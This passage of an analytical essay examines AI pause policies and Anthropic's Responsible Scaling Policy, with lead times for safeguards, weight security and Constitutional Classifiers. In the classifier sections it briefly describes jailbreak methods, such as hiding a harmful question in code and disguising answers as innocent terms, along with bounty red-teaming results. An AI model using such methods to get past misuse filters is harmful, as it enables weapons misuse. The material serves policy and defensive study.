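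The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite view. It cares most about slowing down late, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research, making each month worth more. Bostrom also favours a late pause. The disagreement depends partly on whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones. Gan tested this with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research. If all the knowledge carries over, the best time to pause is the very beginning, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half the knowledge is lost and productivity also triples, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, slightly more than the 44.8 points from pausing immediately.

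In Gan's scenario, the existing model keeps running during the pause, whereas Bostrom's late pause comes before full deployment, when the company can keep the system under constraint. A late pause looks better if it also restricts use of the model that made it necessary.

Gan's results also depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. One rule in the model slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling. With the assumed productivity, this delays progress by up to 12 months. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the delay is 25 months, and at a quarter it is 52. A company that promises to wait until the risk is acceptable therefore doesn't know, even roughly, how long it will have to wait.

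Catch-up is less of a drawback than it sounds, at least on Gan's assumptions. Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because computing power keeps growing and the company later spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. But the model assumes that advancing twice as fast is exactly twice as dangerous per month. People who worry about catch-up fear that hurried advances are worse than that, in which case catch-up could add to the danger after an early pause as well.

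Safer policies reduce the value customers get from AI services. In one type of policy that Gan models, the company first does only safety research and then resumes development. The policy of this type that takes the least value from customers begins with seven and a half months in which they get nothing. They lose 4.1 percent of the value of AI services over five years but 52 percent over two years, because most of the five-year value comes from the far better models at the end. This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. A stricter policy of the same type lowers that chance to 2 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the five-year value. Gan does not convert risk into money, so the model cannot be used to decide whether reducing the risk by six more percentage points is worth losing nearly nine more points of value. The model also leaves out company profits and staff.

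Bostrom measures the costs of launching and of waiting in the same unit, years of life for people now alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone is above about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). This is his simplest case, which compares launching now with never launching. When he allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects a burst of safety research once the system exists, so the best course is often to build it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

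Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion does depend on leaving out future generations, for whom extinction is a total loss and a ten-year delay matters little. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. The paper is a good account of what people alive today lose by waiting. It is much weaker as a guide to whether a company should pause release for three months to finish a misuse filter, where the delay is short and the benefit of waiting is fairly well understood.

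### Which pauses are worth the cost?

In his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was much less sure about pauses that fall short of his ideal. That ideal was a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on general improvements in AI capabilities, the algorithmic advances that would contribute to them, and the building of more of the most useful hardware. The pause would end only when people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and it might have to resume soon afterwards. He thought it plausible that the right total length, including a series of small advances with pauses between them, was decades or more.

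He feared a partial pause. If only some countries paused, researchers might move to others. A ban on large training runs might let hardware and algorithms keep improving, which would make progress extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Loosely drafted rules might bind only the developers who already worried about the risks.

Karnofsky thought, with very low confidence, that an American law against training runs larger than the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support and was understood to last until science could bound the risks. He thought so even if the law did nothing at first about hardware or algorithms. He guessed that executive orders with patchy enforcement, which the next administration would probably overturn, would be bad. Catch-up is possible in both cases, but the law would last long enough for safety work to make progress, and would signal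 to other countries that the threat was serious.

Supporters of conditional pauses, which begin when a test finds a dangerous capability, argue that these pauses require less sacrifice than an immediate halt. Safety researchers can study more powerful models before the pause starts, and nobody has to stop what they are already doing. The pause may also last longer, since clearer evidence of danger should make people more willing to continue it.

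An immediate halt is simpler to explain and harder to game than a conditional pause. Its supporters also argue that governments need years to negotiate a treaty, so if countries wait for a warning before pausing, there may be nothing in place to enforce the pause. This objection is strong against a conditional pause between countries but weaker against one by a single company, which can stop its own training run the same day. A conditional pause lets a company avoid pausing for a danger that never arrives, but the company still has to pay for the tests, and for early work on safeguards if it wants any pause to be short.

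By February 2026 Karnofsky had helped lead the rewrite that removed Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause. He defended the change by arguing that companies should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but he worries that very burdensome safeguards with modest benefits divert safety staff from better work, tempt people to satisfy the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose, and turn colleagues and the public against safety measures in general. He thought that meeting the old policy's implied standard for the next level of capability might have meant pausing development for years.

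Karnofsky's test gives commercial loss too much weight. Business pain counts in full any sales that merely move to another company, while the harm from proceeding falls mostly on people outside the company. The test also relies on a ratio, which ignores size. Suppose a company can adopt a small filter that costs 5 units and prevents 30 units of expected harm, or pause release for three months at a cost of 120 units and prevent all 300 units of expected harm. The filter wins on the test because it prevents 6 units of harm per unit of cost, while the pause prevents 2.5. But the filter leaves 270 units of expected harm in place, and its net benefit is 25 units, compared with 180 for the pause.

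Karnofsky could reply that a company which accepts 120 units of pain today may lose the staff, money and goodwill it needs for the next ten filters. If so, those losses should be counted in the 120. The test is a sensible way to decide which safeguards a limited team should build first. But a company deciding whether to pause also needs a level of remaining risk at which it should stop, and the test doesn't give one.

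## Does the threat of a pause speed up work on safeguards?

A forcing function is a rule or public goal that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. Anthropic expected its 2023 policy to act as one, because the company would have to stop scaling if its safeguards were late. The ASL-3 safeguards were ready in May 2025, when Anthropic activated them as a precaution. Preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5 never progressed as quickly, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the required pause with a list of public goals.

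### How a rule gets a safeguard built

A misuse filter needs work from many people who have other duties. Karnofsky lists the jobs behind Anthropic's filter. Engineers have to build it into the company's products, keep it cheap and fast, and update it as the products change. Someone has to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks and decide which customers to exempt. Partners that offer the model on their own platforms have to run the same filter. These jobs fall to departments with different managers, priorities and opinions about what is dangerous, and a delay in any one department gives attackers a way around the filter.

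When a company publishes a rule that it won't launch a model without a safeguard such as a filter, the team that wants to ship the next model needs the filter as much as the safety team does. A manager who thinks the danger is exaggerated no longer has to be persuaded, because the company has already publicly committed to requiring it.

The rule also gives somebody authority across departments. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the filters, and met regularly with people from many teams. The rule also makes failure embarrassing, because outsiders can compare the company's safeguards with its own standard. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues have proposed changes to the filters since then, people have often pointed out that the company would have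 to explain them in the next update.

Only the launch condition depends on a pause. Authority and embarrassment can speed up work on safeguards under any public goal that the leadership supports, and Karnofsky thinks they accounted for most of the speedup at Anthropic. If he is right, a company can drop the threat of a pause and keep most of the benefit.

Early arguments for these policies gave the pause a bigger role. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in 2023 that responsible scaling policies are "pauses done right". He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to get that condition written into the policies. He thought companies would agree to this more readily than to an immediate halt, because they would be giving up possible future gains rather than present ones.

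Hubinger applies his argument most strongly to models that might be able to take over from humans. Nobody knew what test could show that such a model was safe, and he wanted the policies to admit this and leave an explicit gap. A company that reached this level could not scale further until it had made enough progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to understand what the model was doing. In the meantime, it would have to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

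He also wanted governments to make the voluntary policies binding before companies got that far. Otherwise, each company enforces its own pause. One reader objected that a company that pauses "until" it believes things are safe still faces the same competitive pressure and will want to lift the pause as quickly as possible. That pressure can also lead a company to change the rule before any pause begins.

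### The filters built for ASL-3

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks better than they would have without something very much like the policy. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. His claim covers only a narrow set of uses, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also lists its filters against these uses among the policy's successes.

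The filters are called Constitutional Classifiers because they are models trained to classify text as harmful or harmless using a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* and said the work was part of Anthropic's scaling policy commitments. They had a language model without safety training write sample requests and answers for each category in the constitution. They then produced more samples by translating and rewording these and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, while the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

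The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon needs many detailed, correct answers and usually can't tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally isn't much help.

An estimated 183 people actively attacked a prototype, for bounties of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then added many more examples of harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and switched to a smaller classifier. They tested this improved version against automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons.

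Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in about a week. Four teams won bounties, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

The latest version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), was designed to address two weaknesses in the old one. Attackers could scatter a harmful question through computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavorings, which looked innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. The new filter therefore checks the answer together with the request.

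That alone increased the computation required by half, so the researchers split the work into two stages. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange using almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of them to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of an automatic refusal.

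| Version | Result against attackers | Harmless requests refused | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No jailbreak answered all ten questions, even at half the normal detail | About 44% of all traffic refused | More than the improved version |
| Improved version, January 2025 | Success of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% |
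| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, January 2026 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

Some comparisons between versions overstate the improvement. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the new refusal rate is 87 percent lower than the original system's. But Cunningham and colleagues also measured a previous-generation filter on production traffic, and it refused 0.073 percent of requests. Compared with that filter, the refusal rate fell by about a third. The saving in computing is more reliable. The new filter needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation.

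The gain in security is real but uncertain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of the filter, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new generation. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in the new one. If the attempts were independent, a filter no better than the old one would do this well about 12 percent of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

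Attackers who get past the safeguards may also get worse answers. On a test of graduate-level science, one of Anthropic's models scored 74 percent normally, but 32 and 49 percent under two jailbreaks that disguise the question and the answer. The gap between the two jailbreaks' scores worried the researchers because it suggests attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic published the cheaper filter eight months after it activated ASL-3. By then, the company believed its safeguards met the standard, so the threat of a pause cannot easily explain this stage of the work. A more likely explanation is that, once the rule required a filter, Anthropic had a commercial reason to build one that used less computing and annoyed fewer customers.

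### Would Anthropic have built the filters anyway?

Anthropic says some other companies have built similar classifiers to block help with biological weapons. One is OpenAI, whose system also has two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more computing power examines those that are. Under its framework, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards before it could release a model at the High level, but had to halt development only at Critical. A company can therefore build this kind of filter without a threat to stop training like Anthropic's. A rule against release may be enough, or the company may fear lawsuits, regulation or damage to its reputation if its model helped a terrorist.

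The comparison is imperfect because the companies influenced each other. Anthropic's policy came first, and Anthropic believes it encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own. Anthropic also published the design of its filters. If rivals built filters partly because of Anthropic's policy, those filters count in the policy's favor.

The best evidence that the policy mattered is still the testimony of Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies and works at Anthropic. He has some credibility on this point because he praises the old policy's effect on the filters while arguing for its replacement. He has more of a stake in which part of the policy worked, because he removed the pause and kept the public goals, which are the part he credits. He gives no figures on how many people worked on the filters before and after the rule made them a condition of launch. He is also unsure whether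 the filters deserved all the energy the company put into them.

### Security work

The other half of ASL-3 was protection against theft of the model's weights, and here the policy had a more mixed effect. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan with seventeen kinds of security measures, ranging from software inventories to fake model weights that act as bait for intruders. According to Karnofsky, the effort went mostly into a handful of measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The October plan had not listed those limits.

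The limits work because weights are very large files, and a thief who has broken in still has to copy them out. Anthropic says that unusual bandwidth use can reveal the theft and let security systems block it. To use invented figures, one terabyte of weights would take about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second but about 28 hours at ten megabytes per second, which gives defenders much more time to notice. Anthropic says that building the limits also forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

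Karnofsky thinks the limits were a pretty good bet and welcomes the larger security effort, but he is less sure that model weights deserved so much of the attention. He worries that everyday security was neglected. This is a predictable drawback of a forcing function, because people work on whatever the rule covers, and a standard for preventing weight theft did not prioritize small general improvements.

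Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others thought it didn't require protection against such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably meets that version even without the limits on outbound data, its most prominent security project. Anthropic adopted this easier reading when it changed a footnote in May 2025. Security is therefore a weaker example of the forcing function than the filters, because Anthropic may have met the easier version without that project and did not meet the harder one.

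### Why preparation for ASL-4 and ASL-5 stalled

In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross two higher thresholds within two years, one for helping state weapons programs and the other for dramatically speeding up AI research. The old policy gave little detail about the safeguards these would require. Staff generally understood that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps make its filters withstand them too.

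Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in two years without either a long pause or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. Anthropic makes the same point using SL5, RAND's standard for stopping the most capable state attackers. RAND describes meeting that standard as "currently not possible" and expects that it would probably take help from national security agencies.

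Karnofsky reports that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Apart from efforts that would probably fail, staff could only improve security bit by bit and hope that a government-imposed pause on everybody or slower AI progress would keep the requirements from applying soon.

The threat of a pause also put Karnofsky under enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he was close to those decisions and is not an independent judge. Anthropic could also have avoided the problem by writing lenient definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, but says it decided against this because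 doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

A company threatened with a pause can try to avoid it by finishing the safeguard, interpreting the test results leniently, or relaxing the standard. Finishing the safeguard may well be the easiest option when it is within reach, but the other two become much more tempting when it is years away.

The loss of urgency is still odd. Suppose the safeguards are 60 months away and the threshold is 24 months away, so the pause would last 36 months. A team that finishes its part of the work one month sooner cuts the pause to 35 months. That month is worth as much to the company as a month saved from a three-month pause, so a manager who expected to sit through the whole pause would have good reason to hurry.

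Part of the explanation may be that nobody knew which projects would bring the date forward, but few people probably expected a pause that long either. Karnofsky himself does not believe that any leading AI company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. A company facing years of delay would change the policy first, as Anthropic did. The ASL-4 experience is therefore good evidence that a threat fails to speed up work when people don't believe it, but it provides much less evidence about credible threats, such as the binding government rules that Hubinger wanted.

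### Should targets be achievable?

Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, and also robustly beneficial, meaning that the company is unlikely to regret the effort later. The old policy based its targets on what would make the risk low. He had gone along with this partly because he assumed companies would object to anything they could not do, and partly because some targets that looked impossible might prove achievable. He compares the new approach to a runner who runs faster when aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

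This fits what happened at Anthropic, though there are only a few cases and they differ in other ways. Building a misuse filter is a machine-learning problem, which AI companies are good at solving, whereas security against attacks by states may depend on people and powers that no AI company has.

Companies also can't easily know in advance what is achievable. A sceptical manager could reasonably have called the goal unrealistic when the prototype filter refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic. By December 2025, Anthropic's researchers had a filter that refused 0.05 percent. A company that sets only achievable targets may give up on problems like this too early, and it has a commercial interest in doing so when the solution would be expensive.

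A company can meet every realistic security goal and still have an unsafe model, if that model is safe to build only with security that can stop a state. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the new policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. He accepts that nobody can know all the red lines in advance, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company cannot name any.

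Karnofsky's lesson about motivating staff and Zvi's complaint about when to stop can both be right. A company could keep a firm limit on the risk it will accept and still give its teams achievable goals for the next six months. Karnofsky argues against combining Anthropic's old policy with the new goals, because teams would then have two incompatible sets of priorities. That is a fair objection to keeping the old list of required safeguards as a work plan, but a weaker one to a limit that only determines when the company must stop, since teams would not have to plan their daily work around it.

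### The record of the Frontier Safety Roadmap

With its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic is trying to keep up the pressure to build safeguards without relying on a pause. Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to lower the roadmap's goals just because it "simply can't execute". Full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive an unredacted version of the roadmap. Karnofsky expects that missing a goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

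By April 2026, Anthropic had completed two early goals, starting two "moonshot" security projects and writing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. The table compares the original dates of four larger goals with Anthropic's account of them on October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of the moonshot security projects | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
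| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Fulfilled by its Advanced AI Framework |
| Systematic checks that Claude's training and behavior follow its published constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms the public bug bounty | January 1, 2027 | Completed early |

The Roadmap's clearest success is its goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the people who had tried to break its biological weapons filters for bounties between April and September 2026. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filter, the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs took weeks to months.

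Anthropic did this with no threat of a pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal can be enough. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and has promised a fuller account later. It also finished more than two months early, which might mean the goal wasn't very ambitious. The result is mixed news for the filters, because outsiders with comparable models might be able to build a similar attacker.

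The moonshot projects show how Anthropic now handles the kind of problem that stalled under ASL-4. Teams work on tasks they can finish, and nobody has to make the company safe from state attackers by a certain date. In one project, Anthropic built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security to measure how much slower staff would work. In the other, it built a tool that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also says it plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. These projects still leave it far from the protection that the old policy seemed to require.

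Anthropic postponed the first phase ten days before it was due so that it could reassign people to a broad effort to fix ordinary security weaknesses. Karnofsky thought the old policy had crowded out this work, so the freedom to move a deadline had a benefit here. The broad effort is not due until July 1, 2027.

In May, Anthropic also decided not to set a new dated goal for data retention. It said it was undertaking a major project in this area anyway, and that its other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but outsiders can no longer check its progress against a date.

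The biggest retreat was on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. In the May edition of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promised a systematic review of its training data and regular assessments of its models' behavior. It carried out the assessments and reviewed a representative sample of the data, but stopped routine reviews because the sample revealed nothing that existing checks had missed. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective.

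Dropping the check left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, one of its four subject areas, though it can be sensible to drop a check that finds nothing. In the same document, Anthropic says it is plausible that its models could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to be running systematic alignment audits consistently by then, but it has set no date for this and does not promise to delay the models if the audits are not in place.

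## How early must work on safeguards begin?

A company avoids a pause if it starts work on a safeguard at least one lead time before its models reach the threshold. In the running example, the safeguards take nine months and the models reach the threshold in six, so the company needed to start three months ago. The six months are a forecast, so the table shows how long the pause would last for four start dates if the capability arrives on time, two months early, or two months late.

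| Work on safeguards starts | Capability arrives in 4 months | In 6 months, as forecast | In 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months ago | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three months ago | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Today | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| In three months | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A company that started three months ago must pause for two months if the capability comes early, but saves no time if it comes late, because it would not have paused even on the expected date. Planning for the most likely date therefore leaves too little margin. If the three arrival dates are equally likely, the company's average pause is two-thirds of a month, which costs about 27 units at the earlier invented figure of 40 units a month. Starting two months sooner would have removed the risk of a pause for 10 units, at the earlier figure of 5 units per month of early work.

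### How a policy gives warning

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic combined regular tests, a safety buffer, forecasts and an early description of the next level's safeguards. It measured progress in effective compute, which doubles when the computing power used in training doubles or when better algorithms make training twice as efficient.

Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to trigger while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the level Anthropic considered dangerous. If a model falls just short of triggering one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, it would still need about 1.5 times as much to reach that level, so training can continue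 while staff run the second test.

Before each training run, Anthropic would forecast the model's capabilities, including how likely it was to reach the next level. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect guide to risk, but a company can forecast compute early in development and use it to identify models that need more scrutiny. Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards while its models were still at ASL-2, and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

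| Anthropic's policy | When it tests or reports | Buffer | When it specifies the next safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 6x | One level ahead |
| Version 2.2, May 2025 | After 4x in effective compute or six months of other improvements | No number; the model must be "sufficiently far" below the threshold | Before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold |
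| Version 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models | No number | Describes the argument a developer should make, without a fixed list of controls |

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped the 6x figure for the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Staff also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round.

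The change to the last column matters more for lead times. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level one step ahead, reasoning that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in groups. Instead, it would identify the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. A company could meet that deadline by writing down the required safeguards the day before training starts, which would leave no time to build them. The old promise would have come due in about May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

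### How many months is a buffer worth?

A buffer in effective compute buys less time when progress is faster. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a buffer of size *b* lasts

12 × ln *b* / ln *g* months.

Anthropic uses ninefold growth as its example of a normal year, not as a measurement of its own progress. At that rate, a 6x buffer lasts 9.8 months. If the exponential growth rate doubled, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last 4.9 months.

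Some of that time passes before anyone runs a test. The next table shows how many months remain when a test triggers, assuming a true 6x buffer and smooth growth. The last two columns show the worst case, in which the model passes the trigger point just after a test. Both assume that the company also tests after each fourfold increase, if that comes before the next scheduled test.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Test triggers at once | Tests every three months | Tests every six months |
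|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 19.6 | 16.6 | 13.6 |
| 9x | 9.8 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 81x | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose a company starts nine months of work on safeguards only after the test triggers. At ninefold growth, it finishes just in time if the test triggers at once. In the worst case, it must pause for about two months if it tests every three months, or five if it tests every six. At 81-fold growth, it must pause for at least four months, however often it tests. If the safeguards team also waited a month for the results to be analysed, each of these pauses would be a month longer.

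Growth is also uneven. If a four-month training run uses computing power at a steady rate, the model's effective compute quadruples in the final three months, because the run uses three-quarters of its computing power in that time. A company that tests only finished models could pass through most of a 6x buffer in a single run, which is why version 1.0 called for tests partway through.

These calculations assume that training continues after the test triggers, but version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed that only if the security measures for the next level were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic had to stop training immediately. The buffer kept the model below the dangerous level but gave the safeguards team no extra time before the pause. In the running example, if the test triggers two months before the model would reach the dangerous level and the company must stop immediately, the pause lasts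 five months instead of three.

To shorten the pause, a policy needs an earlier signal that starts work on safeguards without stopping training. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included such a signal, and Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished by the time a model could independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit the next increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until the safeguards were in place. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a twofold limit would bring the next check after 3.8 months instead of 7.6.

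### How long do real safeguards take?

In September 2023, Anthropic was already preparing the ASL-3 measures and had started the security work. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, 20 months later. Researchers described an improved version of the misuse filter in January 2025, about four months before its use was required. These are calendar times, and Anthropic might have moved faster if the danger had been closer.

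If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it increases about 39-fold in 20 months. A 6x buffer would have left far too little time to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards if Anthropic had waited for a test to trigger the work. Anthropic had more time because it had described the safeguards before it needed them. It also expected in 2023 that the requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", which was about right.

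A company that starts late can sometimes use a cruder safeguard while it builds the proper one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed measures that gave the same level of assurance but were quicker to install, such as blocking the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If blocking every question about pathogens takes one month and building a precise filter takes nine, a company can block the questions and release the model on time, though biologists will get little use from it until the filter is ready.

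Security is harder to speed up. Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on ASL-3 security, and a company can't hire that many specialists quickly. RAND's standards for stopping state attackers, SL4 and SL5 (the highest), take even longer to meet.

| Safeguard | Evidence about its lead time | Can early work replace a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | Four months from improved version to required use; up to 20 months in all | Yes, if the company starts well ahead |
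| ASL-3 security | About 20 months, to a standard that Anthropic narrowed in the final month | Yes, if the company starts well ahead |
| Security against states, such as SL4 | More than two years, by Karnofsky's account, unless security comes far ahead of everything else | Only with several years' notice |
| SL5 | No known lead time; RAND calls it "currently not possible" | Not at present |

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, two years' notice would require a buffer of 81x. A test would have to detect the danger in a model with about one-eightieth of the dangerous model's effective compute, and such a model might show no sign of it.

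Preparation can therefore replace a pause only when people know which safeguard to build and can finish it before the capability arrives. A company facing a threshold that requires SL5 can fund research and fix ordinary weaknesses in the meantime, which may shorten the eventual pause. But the company can't work out how early to start in order to avoid a pause, because nobody knows how long the work will take.

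### OpenAI's preparation for biological risk

In 2025, OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse to its products before it needed them. Its *Deep research System Card* (February 2025) rates the research tool's chemical and biological risk as Medium, one level below High. The company explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, and that it expected stronger models to need more planning and coordination.

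OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) forecast that upcoming models would reach High in biology, the level at which a model can meaningfully help people with only basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already installed early versions of its safeguards in models still below High, such as o3. It trained the models to withhold detailed laboratory instructions, ran monitors that blocked suspicious answers, and sent some cases to human reviewers. To test the safeguards, it paired biologists with people skilled at breaking them, since few testers had both kinds of expertise.

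Using the safeguards on weaker models let OpenAI fix problems in the human review process while mistakes were less dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company thought it needed "near perfection", with people ready to catch harmful uses that the automated systems missed.

OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on July 17, 29 days after the forecast. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged to Fortune (2025) that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI activated the safeguards anyway. If it had started work on them only when it published its forecast, it would have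 had less than a month to build them.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a company can prepare misuse safeguards ahead of time, but weak evidence that it can do the same for security. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls its framework required at the High level. The post also says the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

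### When AI speeds up AI research

Warning time shrinks most when the dangerous capability is speeding up AI research, because the model then leaves less time to prepare for its successors. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, proposes a policy for this case. The policy covers software progress, meaning improvements that do not come from more computing power, and sets the danger level at three times the pace of 2020 to 2023. For example, if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for training every 12 months in that period, the danger level would be halving it every four months.

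Forethought proposes an early warning when software progress reaches twice its old pace. A company would measure its progress every two months. If it had made three years' worth of progress at the old pace in the last 18 months, plausibly because of AI, it would pause unless strong protections were in place. The long window reduces the risk of a false alarm from a few unusually fast months, but it can delay the warning. If AI suddenly tripled the pace, the company would reach the threshold only after nine months, during which it would have made 27 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

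Forethought allows a shorter window if the company is confident that AI caused the acceleration, so that a year's progress in six months is enough to trigger the warning. Progress would reach that level three months after the same sudden jump, but the company might not notice for up to two more months because of the gap between measurements.

Because acceleration could be sudden, the proposal also includes a direct test of whether models can do many research tasks on their own. A company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that fails at least half of them could not greatly speed up research. If a model passed but the company doubted the result, it would pause development and run a controlled trial, giving a few employees access to the model and comparing their productivity with that of colleagues without access. If it then decided to continue, it would review that decision every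 month for six months.

Several of the required protections would take a long or unknown time to put in place. They include security that can stop both a well-resourced state and the company's own best models, and safeguards that can prevent a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors. A responsible outside organisation would also have to approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to advance capabilities rapidly. A company that waited for the warning before starting on these would probably face a long pause.

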